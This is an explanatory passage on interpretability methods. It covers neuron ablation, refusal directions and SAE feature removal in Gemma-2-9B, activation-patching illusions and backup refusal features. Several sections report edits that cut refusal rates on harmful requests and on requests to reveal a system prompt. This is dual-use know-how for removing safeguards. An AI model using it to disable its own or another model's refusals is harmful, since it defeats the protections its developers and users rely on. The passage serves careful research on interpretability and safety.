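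The edit may still work only on the cases used to find it. Testing it on new prompts shows whether the effect extends beyond the original wording, and testing it on held-out classes shows whether it extends to other kinds of case. Tests on other classes are necessary because, in Joad and colleagues' experiments with eleven refusal classes, removing one class's direction sometimes stopped refusals in classes that were not used to compute it. A test result is also much weaker evidence if the researcher used it to choose the edit.

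Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, built a much larger table, with 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of MLP neurons that seemed to matter most. They then replaced those neurons' activations with the values from a slightly altered problem and measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks. This gives 46 × 45 = 2,070 cells, which leave out each edit's effect on the task used to choose it.

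| Neurons chosen from | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The pattern was similar when the researchers edited a different number of neurons, and whether they set them to zero or to their average. The rows also act as controls for one another, because each edit changes the same number of neurons and those neurons all matter for some task. This comparison is stricter than one with random neurons, many of which may do little.

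Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to subject matter instead of doing the reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues examined GPT-2, an older model that can represent word meanings but scored no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. The important neurons in GPT-2 separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

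Whether these edits count as selective depends on which tasks each column covers. An edit chosen from an addition task may be selective for formal reasoning but not for addition, because it also impairs other formal tasks. The averages can also obscure large side effects in individual cells. The edits replace whole neurons, so the table doesn't show that projecting out a direction would be equally selective.

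### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) built a small table of this kind for refusals in Gemma-2-9B. They compared harmful requests with self-reference requests, which ask the model to reveal information such as its system prompt (the hidden instructions it receives before a conversation). They used ordinary factual questions as the baseline for both.

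They found one direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary questions and another that does the same for self-reference requests. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.25, so projecting out either would remove only about 6% of the other's squared length. Each edit in the table instead removed 250 SAE features associated with one type of request, at layer 20 of 42, rather than projecting out a direction. The table shows the share of requests that the model refused.

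| Features removed | Harmful requests | Self-reference requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 harm features | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 self-reference features | 95% | 35% | 0% |
| 250 random features | 100% | 100% | 0% |

This clear double dissociation rules out a single process that raises and lowers both refusal rates together. As more features were removed, refusals in the target class fell while refusals in the other class stayed near their original level, so the selective results don't depend on removing one particular number of features.

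Each cell has only 10 to 20 test prompts. The drop from 100% to 55% is too large to be chance with 20 prompts, but a cell that stays at 100% does not rule out a smaller effect. If an edit stopped one refusal in seven, a test with 20 prompts would still show no loss about 5% of the time.

The random control may also be too weak. It sends the activation through the same SAE, so it rules out the SAE's imperfect copy as the cause of the losses. But only about 91 of the SAE's 16,000 or so features fire at a time. If Khindkar and Povarova drew their random features from the whole dictionary, a set of 250 would contain only one or two active ones, and removing the set would barely change the activation. A better control would remove random features that fire about as strongly as the targeted ones.

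Removing 250 features is also a much broader edit than removing one direction, because the features can span up to 250 dimensions. They may include most of what distinguishes a harmful request from an ordinary question. Only three of the 15 top-ranked harm features directly concern harm, while others concern subjects such as biology procedures and programming. The model may therefore refuse less because the edit removed information about the request's subject. Testing whether the edited model can still describe the request would help to check this explanation.

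### How the measure changes the table

The refusal rates above come from a classifier that looks for certain phrases. The researchers also had a language model label each answer as a formal refusal, a deflection (which avoids the request without openly refusing) or neither.

| Requests | Edit | Refused, by phrases | Judge: formal refusal | Judge: deflection | Judge: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
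| Harmful | None | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful | Harm features removed | 55% | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Self-reference | None | 100% | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Self-reference | Self-reference features removed | 35% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

According to the judge, the model still refused or deflected 90% of self-reference requests after the self-reference edit. Most of the fall from 100% to 35% in the phrase classifier's refusal rate therefore seems to be a change in wording. The classifier is supposed to count deflections as refusals, but it evidently missed many that the edited model wrote.

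The judge also scored how fully each answer complied with the request, from 0 to 5. Removing the harm features raised the score on harmful requests by 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 1.50. Removing the self-reference features raised the score on self-reference requests by 0.20, with an interval of −0.15 to 0.55. Because the second interval includes zero, the compliance scores provide evidence for only one half of the double dissociation.

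### Separate detectors or separate mechanisms?

The two directions use the same ordinary questions as a baseline, which can affect the cosine between them. Khindkar and Povarova therefore trained another classifier to separate harmful requests directly from self-reference requests, and it sorted held-out prompts perfectly. Along its axis, harmful requests averaged 81.2, self-reference requests −78.4 and ordinary questions 2.9. They conclude that the two kinds of request occupy different regions and that the shared baseline didn't create the difference.

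The conclusion is reasonable, but it is more about the requests than the refusals. Requests about weapons and requests about a system prompt differ in subject, so a classifier could probably separate them even in a model that refused neither. The position of the ordinary questions near the middle adds little evidence, because the differences of means from the ordinary questions to the two kinds of request have similar lengths, 146 and 133. If the lengths were equal, the ordinary questions would be exactly halfway, whatever the cosine between the two differences.

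A further experiment added the harm direction, computed as a difference of means, to the activations on ten self-reference requests. Adding it at twice its natural size raised the rate of content-safety phrases, such as "harmful" and "illegal", from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused over 80% of the requests, but it explained its refusals in terms of harm. When asked for its safety guidelines, for example, it said it couldn't provide information that might hurt others.

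The list of phrases includes "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects an increase in formulaic refusals of any kind. The reverse experiment, adding the self-reference direction on harmful requests, had a smaller effect. It raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75, compared with 0.22 for a random direction. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, adding the harm direction again changed the wording, but stronger additions made the output incoherent.

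The transfer of wording shows that later layers can use the harm direction on self-reference requests too. A table that records only whether the model refuses would omit this. The experiment doesn't show that the harm direction normally contributes to these refusals, because the researchers added far more of it than such requests usually contain.

The results at layer 31 also suggest that refusals of harmful requests and of self-reference requests share a mechanism. Removing 250 harm features there raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.75 and with self-reference requests by 0.65 (interval 0.05 to 1.35). The top harm features at this layer concern apologies and warnings, whereas those at layer 9 concern procedures and chemical reactions.

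Khindkar and Povarova argue that the effects at different layers favour two separate refusal circuits over two detectors that feed one shared circuit. The self-reference edit already has some effect at layer 9, while the harm edit has almost none before layer 20. But two detectors that feed a shared circuit could also develop at different depths. If their signals merge after layer 20, that would explain why the harm edit is selective at layer 20 but also affects self-reference refusals at layer 31. The table is therefore good evidence of separate signals at layer 20, but not of separate mechanisms all the way to the answer.

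### An edit can work through an unused pathway

Even with large samples and good controls, clean results can mislead because an edit may change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied *activation patching*, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another prompt.

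The simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, ignoring the first. The output therefore comes entirely from the third value. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the ignored value with the dormant one. For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Replacing the component along v with its value for an input of 5 adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if v carried the input, but this happens because the edit switched on the dormant value in response to a difference in the ignored one.

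Projecting out v is just as misleading. It turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output becomes 2 × (−x/2) + x = 0 for every x. The third value is still x, but the edit has changed the second value from 0 to −x/2, which cancels the third value's contribution to the output. An experimenter who saw the behaviour disappear might wrongly conclude that v was its mechanism.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, visit a shop and John then hands something to someone. The correct completion is "Mary". The researchers searched for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, once inside an MLP layer and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the model on average prefers neither name, and above 100%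 it on average prefers the wrong one.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% |
| Part of the MLP direction that the output matrix reads | 13.5% |
| Part of the MLP direction that the output matrix ignores | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% |

Replacing one direction inside the MLP had a large effect, but replacing the whole activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the correct preference. This mismatch is a warning sign that the edit may not have isolated a mechanism. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero, so the effect had depended on a part that can't change the output by itself.

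The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect (127.5%) under the same check. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching is less likely to produce this illusion in the residual stream. Many later layers read from the stream, so a direction that none of them use should be harder to find there than inside one MLP.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these effects as facts about how networks spread information across many units. They also show that the direction (0, 0, 1) in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true one, can fail the proposed check. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

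This result depends on leaving the part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, patching gives the full 5. But the corresponding part of the misleading direction v then also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the network's distinction between true and misleading directions is artificial, since rotating the hidden coordinates can swap their roles.

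The evidence from GPT-2 is also disputed. Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A shift in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50% on the measure in the table without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this measure in their original paper, arguing that several components often contribute to one prediction, so a component that consistently removes half the preference still matters.

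Wu and colleagues also object that, in a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. They argue that researchers should fit directions to many examples and test them on different ones. The two groups later came closer to agreeing. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote Wu and colleagues' reply, is also a co-author of the published version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which reports that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

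A direction computed as a difference of means over many prompts should be less prone to this problem than one found by searching for the largest effect. For either kind of direction, researchers can compare the edit with replacing the whole component, and check whether the edit's effect depends on a part of the direction that later weights map to zero.

### Other features can take over

An edit can also appear selective because another part of the model has compensated for the damage. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of redundant refusal features that stay dormant unless earlier features are suppressed.

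Suppose a model adds a warning when a read-out exceeds 3. The component along a direction v, called b, is normally 4 and contributes 4 to the read-out. A backup unit contributes max(0, 4 − b), and everything else contributes 1. The backup therefore adds nothing, and the read-out is 5. Projecting out v sets b to 0, but the backup then adds 4, so the read-out is still 5 and the model still adds the warning.

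If removing v also stopped refusals, the table would show a change only in refusals, and v would seem to contribute only to refusal. But v normally supplies four fifths of the read-out for warnings. Varying the strength of the edit wouldn't reveal this contribution, because if b falls to 2, the backup adds 2 and the total remains 5.

Compensation can also hide an edit's effect on its own target. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which backup components made important parts of a model look unimportant. *Systemic neuropsychology* raises a similar problem for brain injury, where compensation can contribute to a double dissociation even if the functions don't have separate components.

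To detect compensation, researchers need to measure what happens between the edit and the final answer. In the warning example, the read-out falls from 5 to 1 immediately after the edit and returns to 5 only when the backup unit responds. Holding the backup at its original output of 0 would keep the read-out at 1, and the warning would disappear.
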